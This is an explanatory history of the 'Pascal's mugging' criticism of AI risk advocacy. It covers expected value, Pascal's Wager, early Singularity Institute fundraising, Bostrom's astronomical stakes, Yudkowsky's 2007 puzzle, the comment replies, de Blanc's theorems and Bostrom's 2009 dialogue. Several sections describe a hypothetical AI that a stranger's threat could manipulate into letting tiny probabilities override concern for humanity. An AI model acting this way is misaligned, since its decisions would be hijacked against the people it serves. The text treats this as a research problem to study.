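# History of the Pascal's mugging charge against AI risk advocacy

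## Expected value, Pascal's Wager and the first AI risk charity

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a few dollars and promises or threatens something enormous. A person who weighs every outcome by its probability hands over the money, because even a minute chance of so large an outcome outweighs the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and the founder of the first charity devoted to AI risk, published the thought experiment in 2007 as a puzzle about how an AI should weigh tiny probabilities. Critics later used it against his charity, and then against AI risk advocacy in general. Their charge is that the argument for working on AI risk is persuasive only because it multiplies a tiny, poorly supported probability by vast stakes.

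### Expected value, utility and priors

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* illustrates this with a coin game that costs a dollar to play. Heads pays three dollars and tails pays nothing, so the player ends up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, each with probability 1/2:

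(2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2

Not playing is worth 0, so someone who maximises expected value plays. A $1 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1.5 million has expected winnings of $1.50. Subtracting the price leaves 50 cents, so by this measure the ticket is as good as the coin bet, although almost everyone who buys it loses. Only the product of probability and value counts, so a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero.

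Dollars are a poor measure of what people care about, so decision theorists use utilities instead. A utility function scores each outcome by how good it is. A bounded utility function has a highest and a lowest possible score, while an unbounded one has neither. The difference matters little for everyday choices but a great deal for long shots. If the status quo scores 0 and the best possible outcome scores 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of a reward adds at most 0.001 to the expected value, however large the promised reward. Without a maximum score, the promised reward can be large enough to outweigh its low probability.

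Mathematicians have known about this problem since 1713, when Nicolas Bernoulli described what is now called the St Petersburg paradox. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and collects $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible flip adds a dollar to the expected payout (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, then 1/8 × 8), so the sum grows without limit and no finite price for the game is too high. The paradox goes away if each extra dollar matters less than the one before, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that it returns if the game pays out in utility instead of money. Some philosophers respond by bounding the utility function, which means that saving another billion lives eventually counts for almost nothing. Others, in a tradition that goes back to Bernoulli, would treat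 very small probabilities as zero, but then someone has to decide how small is small enough.

The probabilities in an expected value calculation depend partly on priors. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence at hand, which then raises or lowers it. An observation that is a hundred times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false raises a prior of one in a thousand to about one in eleven, but it raises a prior of one in a billion only to about one in ten million. When direct evidence is thin, the answer depends mostly on the prior, so two people who read the same evidence can reach very different probabilities.

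### Pascal's Wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal left the notes that contain his Wager unfinished, and they appeared in 1670, after his death, in the *Pensées*. He did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that believing is the better bet. If God exists, the believer gains an infinitely happy life; every other outcome has some finite value. Write *p* for the probability that God exists and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ for the finite values. Then:

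Wagering for God: ∞ × *p* + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*) = ∞

Wagering against God: *f*₂ × *p* + *f*₃ × (1 − *p*), which is finite

The answer is the same whether *p* is one in two or one in a trillion. Only a reader who considers the probability exactly zero, or infinitesimal, can avoid the conclusion.

One standard objection, pressed by the philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek, is that infinite values give nearly every action the same expected value, so comparing expected values gives no reason to choose one action over another. On Pascal's figures, tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads has the same infinite expected value as outright belief, because half of infinity is still infinity. So does ignoring Pascal and going out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance of coming to believe anyway.

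The other standard objection is that many gods are possible, and they may offer opposite rewards. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. In a harsher variant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* credits to Michael Martin, a god punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If the rewards and punishments are both infinite, the sum becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Defenders answer that some gods are more probable than others and that people should wager for the more probable one. That may be right, but it requires weighing evidence again, which Pascal had hoped to make unnecessary.

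Pascal's mugging replaces the infinite reward with a vast finite one, so the first objection fails. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager now halves the expected reward, which makes it worse than wagering outright. The objection from many gods still applies, but it is weaker. Opposite possibilities of equal size cancel only if their probabilities match, and when the stakes are vast, even a slight difference in probability leaves a vast difference in expected value. This makes the finite version harder to dismiss than the original.

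People used this kind of reasoning in debates about dangerous technology well before anyone applied it to AI. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised an argument for a total ban on recombinant DNA research. The argument, which he attributed to a writer named Mazzocchi, was that the research might produce a killer bacterium against which humans are helpless, and that a ban was right if this had "even the smallest possibility of occurring". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the argument as giving the bacterium infinite negative value, which would make the argument a version of Pascal's Wager.

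### The Singularity Institute before 2007

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. (It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013.) The institute used "the singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which it at first wanted to hasten. When it gained tax-exempt status, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to design and teach the "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve itself and would grow into the first AI to surpass human beings. He was already writing about how such a program could go wrong, and in the same year *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described design features meant to make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly". The institute, which later became the main target of the Pascal's mugging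 charge, did not concentrate on identifying and managing the risks of AI until about 2005.

Its appeals to donors were modest. Emerson (2004), in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, introduced a staff of three: Tyler Emerson as executive director, Michael Anissimov as advocacy director and Yudkowsky as research fellow. The institute was looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, all of it for a "subsistence salary" so that Yudkowsky could keep developing the theory of Friendly AI. The institute's policy was that the theory had to come first, and that it would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proof that the net result would be good for humanity. The development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. The largest gift in March and April 2004 was $7,000, and some regular supporters gave $10 a month. At the end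 of that year the institute held about $32,450, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the tax filings. Larger donors arrived from 2006, and in 2007 three of them, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave a total of about $323,000.

Emerson thanked donors for seeing the "extraordinary utility" of the work and offered the institute as a rare chance for "rational philanthropy", because greater intelligence would make every other humanitarian problem easier to solve, including Alzheimer's and AIDS. This argument already relied on very large stakes, mostly benefits, but not on a tiny probability. The bulletin put no figure on the institute's chance of success, and its tone was confident. It said that the framework for the seed AI was "close to completion" and that recruitment had begun. A sceptic might well have thought it absurdly unlikely that so small a group would build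 the world's first general AI, but that estimate would not have come from the bulletin.

### "Astronomical Waste"

The very large numbers came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that the supercluster has 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, it could hold 10^23 people, and by this conservative estimate more than 10^13 (ten trillion) potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If future people could live as computer simulations powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^38 lives a century, or 10^29 a second. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay colonisation only by years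 or decades, so whether it happens matters much more than when. He calculated that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual colonisation, that outweighs their effect on its timing, so a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should put reducing existential risk first.

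The argument needs some moral assumptions, chiefly that additional happy lives add value and that distant lives count about as much as near ones. Bostrom was comparing safety with speed, and he did not single out AI. He also did not estimate how likely extinction is or how far anyone's donation would reduce the risk. Still, readers could easily turn his paper into a rule for giving. *Astronomical Waste* (Peter, 2007), a June post on an investor's blog, summarised it as showing that philanthropy ought to go primarily towards preventing extinction. With 10^23 future people at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would save 10^11 lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people now alive.

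### Four claims and two probabilities

The charge makes four claims: the probability is tiny, the stakes are vast, the argument persuades only because of the stakes, and little evidence supports the probability. Any one of these can be true of an argument without the others being true.

Hardly anyone disputes that human extinction would be a vast loss. To test whether the case for preventing it rests entirely on the size of the stakes, we can shrink them and see if the recommendation survives. If there is a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies, the expected loss among the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote is 600 million lives, which is alarming even without counting future people across the Virgo Supercluster. If the chance is one in 10^15, the expected loss among living people is six millionths of a life, and it reaches 100 million only if an advocate counts the 10^23 people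 of the future. The Pascal's mugging charge fits the second case much better than the first.

Bostrom similarly tested his own argument by setting aside people who do not yet exist and the chance that anyone now living will survive to enjoy the riches of space. Extinction would then deprive six billion people of about 40 years of life each. He placed that disaster in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, as very important but not "completely dominating". He therefore needed the astronomical numbers only to give existential risk priority over everything else, not to show that it is a serious problem.

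The amount of evidence behind a probability is also independent of its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gambler who may bet on two tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and knows that they are evenly matched, but she knows nothing about the players in the second. She should give each player a probability of 1/2 in both matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first. A lottery ticket, by contrast, has a tiny chance of winning that can be calculated exactly. A critic can therefore call a probability of AI catastrophe made up without thinking that it is small, and an advocate who shows that it is large still has to show that it is well founded.

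People also disagree about what follows from poor evidence. Many critics take it as a reason to give a forecast little weight. Bostrom drew nearly the opposite lesson when he discussed technologies that might let living people survive into the age of space settlement. He argued that technological forecasting has such a poor record that it would be unwarranted to put the chance of these technologies arriving in our time below about 1 per cent. This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but it is less clear how far it extends, since an ignorant forecaster could claim the same 1 per cent for many marvels and disasters at once.

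"The probability" is ambiguous too. It may mean the probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom), which is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Or it may mean the probability of making the difference, which is the chance that one person's work or one donation prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The two can differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, all funded safety research lowers it to 9 per cent, and one donor pays a millionth of the cost. If every dollar does an equal share of the good, the donor's probability of making the difference is 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in a hundred million. A critic can call that figure tiny without disputing the 10 per cent, so an advocate who responds by defending the 10 per cent hasn't addressed the criticism. People disagree about which probability has to be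 small for the charge to succeed. The second probability also depends on whose contribution is counted. In this example, it is one in a hundred million for the single donor and one in a hundred for all the donors together.

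## 2007: a puzzle about how an AI should weigh tiny probabilities

Yudkowsky published *Pascal's Mugging* on 19 October 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which he and the economist Robin Hanson contributed. Bostrom credits the post with the name in his 2009 dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*. Yudkowsky described a technical problem in which an AI that maximises expected value, and sets its priors using a respected theory of prediction, might let a stranger's absurd threat outweigh everything else in its calculations. He did not mention charities or donations, or estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

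### The threat

The stranger in the post demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, the characters live in a computer simulation without knowing it. The stranger is claiming that our world is also a simulation and that he has access to whatever runs it.

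The number is in up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for numbers that are too large for ordinary powers. Multiplication is repeated addition, and raising a number to a power is repeated multiplication. Knuth's arrows continue the series, and each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of powers 3^(3^(3^…)) with 7,625,597,484,987 layers

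A tower with only four layers already has about 3.6 trillion digits. Yudkowsky pointed out that writing 3^^^3 in full would take enormously more atoms than the known universe contains (about 10^80). The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow. It is reached by building a tower with 3^^^3 layers, using the result as the number of layers in the next tower, and repeating this about 3^^^3 times.

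Yet the number takes only six characters to describe, and a short program could compute it, given unlimited time and memory. The puzzle depends on this gap between the size of a number and the length of its description.

### Why the prior does not shrink fast enough

The theory of prediction is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates what the observer sees, and it gives a program *L* bits long a prior probability of 2^−*L*. This is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. For a particular 10-bit program the chance is 1 in 1,024, and each further bit halves it. Simple hypotheses therefore get higher priors than complicated ones, which is a mathematical version of Occam's razor. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its Kolmogorov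 complexity.

Theorists had good reasons to take Solomonoff induction seriously as a model for AI. As *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains, a predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior makes a limited number of mistakes about any sequence a program can generate, and the limit is a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined the prior with the maximisation of expected reward to define AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. No real computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff induction exactly, so Yudkowsky imagined an AI that used "some bounded analogue" of the latter.

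Solomonoff's rule counts the length of a program and ignores how long it runs or how much memory it needs. A program that simulates and kills ten people can be almost identical to one that does the same to 3^^^^3 people, because only the few bits that specify the number differ. Yudkowsky accepted that the mugger's story is much more complicated than it sounds in English. It requires an outer world with room for arbitrarily large simulations, and a mugger who lives in our simulation but communicates with an operator outside it. These requirements lengthen the program and lower the prior, but by about as much for a threat against ten people as for one against 3^^^^3.

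Suppose these complications add 1,000 bits to the program. That multiplies the prior by 2^−1000, or roughly 10^−301. If the mugger threatens ten people, the expected loss is about 10^−300 lives, and nobody should pay five dollars to prevent that. If he threatens 3^^^^3 people, the same factor removes about 301 digits from a number whose digits would not fit in the universe. A billion extra bits would remove only about 301 million digits, and even 3^3^3^3, which is far smaller than 3^^^^3, has 3.6 trillion. Yudkowsky's own example was a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. He wrote that multiplying this by 3^^^^3 gives "pretty much 3^^^^3". The prior would cancel the stakes only if the program for the mugger's story were so long that its length in bits could not be written out.

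The choice of number matters a great deal. Nick Tarleton, an early commenter on the post, suggested that readers who thought 3^^^^3 people physically impossible could substitute something like 10^50, though he admitted that this was "vastly less forceful". Only 167 extra bits of complexity are enough to outweigh 10^50, so a story with 1,000 extra bits would have an expected loss of 10^−251 lives. Bostrom's estimate of 10^23 future people takes only 77 bits to outweigh. Numbers as large as those in *Astronomical Waste* can still outweigh a small probability, but not every probability that a complicated story could reasonably have, so someone who uses them still has to ask how small the probability is.

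### A machine that would pay

Yudkowsky thought the many-gods objection defeated Pascal's original Wager but not the finite version. An AI that calculated the probabilities of opposite outcomes would probably find slight differences between them, and those differences, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would determine what it did.

A person would dismiss the mugger as "just a philosopher out for a fast buck". Yudkowsky worried that an AI has no common sense apart from its code with which to inspect that code and reject an unreasonable result. If a philosopher tried the mugging on such an AI as a joke, a tiny probability of 3^^^^3 deaths could override its concern for everyone on Earth.

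In this version of the puzzle, human survival is one of the ordinary considerations that a mugging would lead an AI to neglect. Yudkowsky asked whether he should worry more about some "Unseen Magical Prankster" than about the fate of the human species in the "mainline" probabilities, meaning the likely course of events. He evidently found the suggestion absurd. Critics later compared his own work on AI to worrying about the prankster.

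Yudkowsky was sure he would not pay, and said he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than hand over five dollars because it seemed rational. But he could not say what rule justified the refusal. He wondered whether he had an instinct against being exploited by arguments that anyone could make, or whether he simply ignored probabilities below some size. He also considered giving lower priors to hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. That would defeat the mugger, but he called it a hack and doubted that it was true. Roughly simulating one human mind takes far less computation than simulating a universe that obeys quantum physics, so an AI with this prior might conclude that the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop".

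Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem in the summer of 2006 with Nick Hay, Marcello Herreshoff and Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University. He still had no satisfactory solution, so he invited analytic philosophers who read the blog to try solving it.

### Replies in the comments

Several readers thought there was nothing to solve, because opposite outcomes cancel. A commenter named Andrew pointed out that the mugger might kill the people even after receiving the money, or spare them if he received nothing. Tom McCabe compared the threat to typing the letters QWERTYUIOP, which might conceivably cause immense suffering in some world that is simulating ours. People type them anyway, since doing so might just as well prevent that suffering. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would calculate the two probabilities without any bias toward finding them equal. If they differed by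 only 2 to the power of minus a googolplex (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), multiplying the difference by 3^^^^3 would still give a number large enough to dominate the decision. Andrew answered that the difference might be negative, in which case paying would make things worse. Yudkowsky called this the "same problem", because the AI would keep its five dollars but its behaviour would still depend on a speculation about wizards.

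McCabe's comparison also leaves out the mugger's threat. Tarleton found it very implausible that a threat to kill 3^^^^3 people was no evidence at all that the speaker would do it. Another commenter imagined a mugger who had always carried out his earlier, smaller threats, which would seem to make the new one slightly more believable. One reasonable answer is that someone who can create and destroy whole populations has little use for five dollars, so the demand may be a sign that he is lying. But that gives the AI a reason to disbelieve him, and the cancelling argument works only if the AI has no reason to favour either side.

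Andrew also objected that Yudkowsky was picking 3^^^^3 "out of the air" and might as well pick a probability of 1/3^^^^3 to go with it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to compute its probabilities by some procedure rather than choose them to suit the occasion, and that the standard procedure doesn't give probabilities anywhere near that small. This is true of Solomonoff induction, but it leaves open whether anyone should build an AI that uses it.

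A commenter named Clough appealed to experience instead. He would be worried if a stranger demanded $5,000 and threatened to kill one person, and only very slightly less worried if the threat were to kill ten. A threat to kill a thousand would worry him about a tenth as much, and he would ignore a threat to kill a million. He concluded that, past a certain size, a threat's credibility falls faster than the threatened harm grows. Yudkowsky replied that the first nuclear physicists, who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, would have been foolish to skip the calculation on the grounds that so many deaths must be very improbable. The universe "doesn't care one way or the other", he wrote, so events do not become less likely merely because they are worse.

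I think the two were talking about different things.

A person making a threat chooses the number, and a liar can easily choose a large one, so a very large number is a reason for suspicion. Nobody chooses the size of a danger to the atmosphere in order to deceive, and physicists can check whether the danger is real. Clough's rule is therefore sensible for threats but unsafe for physical disasters. It also would not solve the problem for Yudkowsky's AI, whose prior probability for the mugger's story hardly falls as the number rises.

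Other replies changed the utilities. A commenter named Steve suggested that each additional death matters less than the one before, just as each additional dollar does. Tarleton responded by having the mugger threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility on the victim's own scale, instead of 3^^^^3 deaths. This works if disutility can grow without limit, however slowly, but fails if it has a maximum.

Neel Krishnaswami argued that the utility function must be bounded, citing the St Petersburg paradox. Yudkowsky replied that casinos have finite resources, so an agent can limit the game in its model of the world without changing its utility function. This reply works for a casino, but it works poorly for the mugger, who claims to have resources from outside the known universe, because Solomonoff induction gives that claim a positive prior.

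Krishnaswami then cited a proof the philosopher Vann McGee published in 1999. McGee showed that if an agent has an unbounded utility function and thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible, someone can construct a Dutch book against it, a set of bets that the agent will accept even though together they guarantee a loss. An agent that uses Solomonoff induction does consider infinitely many states possible. Krishnaswami added that an agent loses nothing by giving up unbounded utility, because any non-negative utility *f* can be replaced by *f*/(*f* + 1), which ranks outcomes in the same order and never reaches 1.

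This change preserves the order of outcomes but may not preserve the order of gambles. For example, utilities of 0, 1 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 0.75. On the original scale, an even chance of 3 or 0 is worth 1.5, which is more than a certain 1. On the new scale, the same gamble is worth 0.375, which is less than a certain 0.5. A bounded function can protect an agent from the mugger because it changes which risks the agent takes, so Yudkowsky had some reason to want an argument for the change beyond its convenience.

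A commenter called "g" proposed a weaker limit, under which a world's utility may grow no faster than the length of its shortest description. He noted in support that killing 3^^^^^3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky awarded him a mock prize for "Scope Insensitivity", the tendency to feel much the same about a harm regardless of how many it affects. Wei Dai suggested valuing people less the more information it takes to locate them in their universe, which limits the total value of any simulated population. Yudkowsky asked whether building a giant arrow in space that pointed at him would then make him more valuable. Dai conceded that this was a serious problem, though he thought the arrow would raise the value of everyone nearby by almost as much.

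Tarleton also observed that an agent known to pay would attract more muggers. He suggested that their false threats might interfere with the response to a real one, so equally vast stakes would also count against paying. Without that interference, the extra muggings seem far too minor to outweigh 3^^^^3 lives. His argument is a reason not to pay strangers who make threats, but it doesn't address vast possibilities that nobody is using as a threat. Another commenter, Mitchell, remarked that people can "pascal-mug" themselves simply by wondering whether 3^^^^3 lives depend on what they do next. The comment that most encouraged Yudkowsky came from Hanson, and it later developed into the leverage penalty.

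### De Blanc's theorems

De Blanc took up a more basic question, which was whether the expected utility of an action even exists for an agent of this kind. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered a very simple agent. It puts a number into an unknown environment, receives a number back, and assigns a utility to the result. It has already seen the results for a finite set of inputs. He made three assumptions:

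- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- A program can calculate a positive floor for each of these probabilities, even if no program can calculate the probabilities themselves.
- The utilities are unbounded, and their absolute size stays at or above some computable function that is also unbounded.

A prior that depends on program length the way Solomonoff's does meets the first two conditions. De Blanc proved that the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried is then undefined.

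The proof uses a sequence related to the "Busy Beaver" numbers. Its *n*th term is the largest output among those of the first *n* programs, in a list of all programs, that finish when run on the input. For any function that a computer can calculate, the sequence exceeds it at infinitely many values of *n*. The probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they cannot shrink fast enough to offset this growth. De Blanc used this to construct infinitely many hypotheses for which probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute size, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge to a finite value. The sum in the St Petersburg game grows steadily towards infinity because every term is +1, but De Blanc's sum can have both positive and negative terms, so it may not tend towards anything.

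This is worse than paying the mugger, since an agent that pays has at least judged paying to be the better choice. If every expected utility is undefined, the agent cannot compare its options. *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that an unbounded utility function would be useless, since its purpose is to compare actions. The problem arises even without a mugger, because the hypotheses that make the sum undefined are present before anyone makes a threat.

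De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly, as AIXI does. The agent's utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. As before, every computable environment has a positive probability with a computable lower bound. The utilities must also be unbounded above in a way that a program can confirm by finding, for any target, a finite run of perceptions that guarantees a utility above it. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utilities are also unbounded below in the same way, it is always undefined. De Blanc wrote the paper in association with the Singularity Institute, so the institute was helping to study the problem before critics used it against the institute.

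De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends, not about the family and friends themselves. He listed four ways to avoid the problem. One is to drop this assumption, though whether expected utility then exists depends on the utility function. Another is to use a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if the utility of a sequence equals its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. This is close to what "g" had proposed in the comments, and it has the same drawback, because a vast number of deaths with a short description would count for little. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, but if it gives a computable world zero probability, it can never learn that it lives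 there. De Blanc suggested that the simplest approach may be to use a bounded utility function, which ensures that expected utility always exists.

People sometimes credit these theorems with more than they prove. LessWrong's summary of the puzzle warns that nobody has shown every agent with an unbounded utility function to be inconsistent. As early as 2007, Tarleton recalled de Blanc making the stronger claim that any consistent utility function must have an upper bound. De Blanc's result also depends on conditions about the prior. In one supposed counterexample, the writer chose which worlds the agent considered possible. A reply in *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* pointed out that de Blanc's theorem does not permit this, because the agent must give a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data.

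Theorists are still working out what conditions a universal agent's utility function must meet. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires it to be continuous, meaning roughly that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In one example, the agent ought to take a certain action eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step. None of these results bears on how probable an AI catastrophe is. They concern idealised agents that consider every computable world, not ordinary donors comparing a few charities.

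### The Singularity Institute in the comments

The institute came up in the thread as a joke within about two days of the post. A commenter named Tiiba had argued that paying the mugger would make "perfect sense" to a true altruist. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone would care to mug Tiiba, since he couldn't quite bring himself to do it. Someone then demanded that Tiiba donate $5 to "SIAI", the institute's initials at the time, or a man in China would die of a heart attack because "we couldn't build FAI [Friendly AI] fast enough".

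The joke casts the institute as the mugger, but it is hardly an accusation. The "we" suggests that the writer sympathised with the institute, and the threat is of a single death, a smaller claim than the institute made in its real appeals. One commenter complained that this was not a proper mugging. Another reply raised the stakes to the entire multiverse, which an unfriendly AI would turn into paperclips unless the reader donated. Both replies probably date from after 2009, when the post had moved to LessWrong and readers could answer individual comments.

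Elsewhere in the thread, one commenter reasoned that if the mugger killed his victims one at a time, one every 18 years, the five dollars would almost certainly do more good at SIAI than in the mugger's hands. Another suspected that the puzzle was related to ordinary utilitarianism with "no discounting and an unbounded future". That is close to the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, but the commenter did not apply it to anyone's fundraising.

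An allegory in one of the threaded replies comes closest to the later charge, but it too is probably from after 2009, since it is a threaded reply. A man with $20 meets two muggers. One has a crude homemade pistol, and the other is unarmed but claims that a sniper friend is watching. The man can't pay both and still afford the bus home through a dangerous part of town. The commenter explained that the pistol stood for military spending, the bus for infrastructure and the imaginary sniper for existential risk mitigation. He wrote that societies that had spent too much on preventing unlikely disasters, such as divine wrath, had succumbed to famine or to their neighbours. He gave no examples and didn't mention AI or the institute.

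## 2009 to 2010: the label moves from machines to people

The victim in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* was a machine, and he hoped his readers would help him protect it. By the end of August 2010, critics were using the phrase "Pascal's mugging" against people who asked for money to reduce existential risk. Yudkowsky had faced an early form of this accusation in 2009, when someone compared one of his arguments to Pascal's Wager.

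### A question over lunch

Yudkowsky described the incident in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, posted on Overcoming Bias in March 2009. Over lunch, he and a companion were discussing why anyone would want a reasoning machine to consider finite numbers with no upper limit. Yudkowsky remarked that the known laws of physics don't allow anyone to go on thinking forever, but our understanding of physics may be wrong. He said that if an infinite future is possible, a species that cuts itself off from it and gets only a very long one has made a mistake that outweighs all its finite mistakes. His companion asked, "Isn't that a form of Pascal's Wager?"

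Yudkowsky considered this a common error. The trouble with Pascal's Wager, in his view, is that the probability is tiny and that equally improbable gods would punish the same act. A large reward is not a flaw in itself. But people hear of a large reward, recognise "the Pascal's Wager fallacy", and assume that the probability must be tiny too, without checking. He met this most often in discussions of cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope that future technology can revive them. He set out the reasoning in four steps:

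- Cryonics has a large payoff.
- Therefore the argument for it works even if the probability is tiny.
- Therefore the probability is tiny.
- Therefore it isn't worth thinking about.

The third step does not follow from the second. Losing a house is bad enough to justify buying insurance even if fires are rare, but the owner can't infer from this how rare fires are.

Yudkowsky argued that both of his examples, cryonics and an infinite future, were reasonably probable on their merits. He reasoned that revival should be possible if the brain stores memories the way neuroscientists think, technology keeps advancing and no disaster strikes the cryonics companies. He granted that a patient might wake in a dystopia and not be allowed to die, but he thought such outcomes too exotic to cancel the good ones. He also pointed out that many simple sets of physical laws permit endless computation. One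 example is Conway's Life, a mathematical model in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few rules. He thought one more discovery on the scale of quantum mechanics might show that our own universe permits endless computation too.

His defence works better for cryonics than for the argument his companion had questioned. If cryonics has a 5 per cent chance of giving someone another thousand years of life, it is worth 50 years in expectation, and even a reward of 40 years would be worth two. For anyone who accepts the 5 per cent, the case for cryonics therefore does not need an enormous payoff, and the dispute is about the probability. An infinite future, by contrast, outweighs every finite consideration at any probability above zero. Yudkowsky may have been right that the probability was respectable, but his argument did not depend on that, and in this way it did resemble Pascal's.

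He did not mention AI risk in the post. His diagnosis applies to anyone who reasons that AI is unlikely to kill everybody because the idea is so extreme. It works much less well against a critic who doubts that a donation will help. People who pay for cryonics are buying their own preservation, so the chance that the payment makes a difference to them is roughly the chance that cryonics works. For donors to AI research, the chance that their money makes the difference is far smaller than the chance of catastrophe, and a critic can see that without inferring anything from the size of the stakes. Harmful outcomes are also harder to dismiss as exotic when a charity hopes to help design the technology it fears.

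### Bostrom's Pascal

Bostrom gave the puzzle a human victim in a dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, which the philosophy journal *Analysis* published in July 2009. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to come to Pascal's house the next day and repay ten times the value of his wallet if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the value. The wallet contains 10 livres, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 20,000 livres would be worth 20. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100, and doubts that the mugger has that much money.

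The mugger then claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" whose magic can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion (10^−15). The mugger asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will also use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16).

Pascal has already agreed that he maximises expected utility, that his utility function is unbounded, and that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. He values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion:

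(10^18 × 10^−16) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over his wallet for an expected profit of 99 happy days. He mentions that he has begun to doubt his reasoning about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that the offer is finite.

Besides changing the victim, Bostrom replaced the threat with a promised reward and left out the AI. Yudkowsky's machine had to compute its probabilities by a fixed procedure, whereas Pascal names a figure when the mugger presses him. The stakes, 10^18 happy days, are also much smaller than 3^^^^3. Under Solomonoff's rule, 60 extra bits of complexity are enough to make that promise worth less than the wallet. Naming a far lower probability would not alone have saved Pascal, because the mugger chooses the reward after hearing the probability.

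This version was much easier to use against people. Nobody had built an AI that ran on Solomonoff induction, but many donors wanted to do as much good as possible and could only guess at very small probabilities. At one point the mugger sounds like a fundraiser, urging Pascal to think of all the little orphans who will benefit. Bostrom did not apply the dialogue to any charity, but a sceptical reader could easily compare it with his *Astronomical Waste*.

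### Can Pascal lower his probability?

The philosopher Peter Baumann replied to Bostrom the same year. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a later LessWrong post, Baumann suggested that the probability of the mugger's honesty should depend on how much he promises. Raising the reward a hundredfold would have to cut its probability a hundredfold, to one in 1,000 quadrillion, for the final offer to be no better than fair. Pascal had reasoned the same way about the 20,000 livres.

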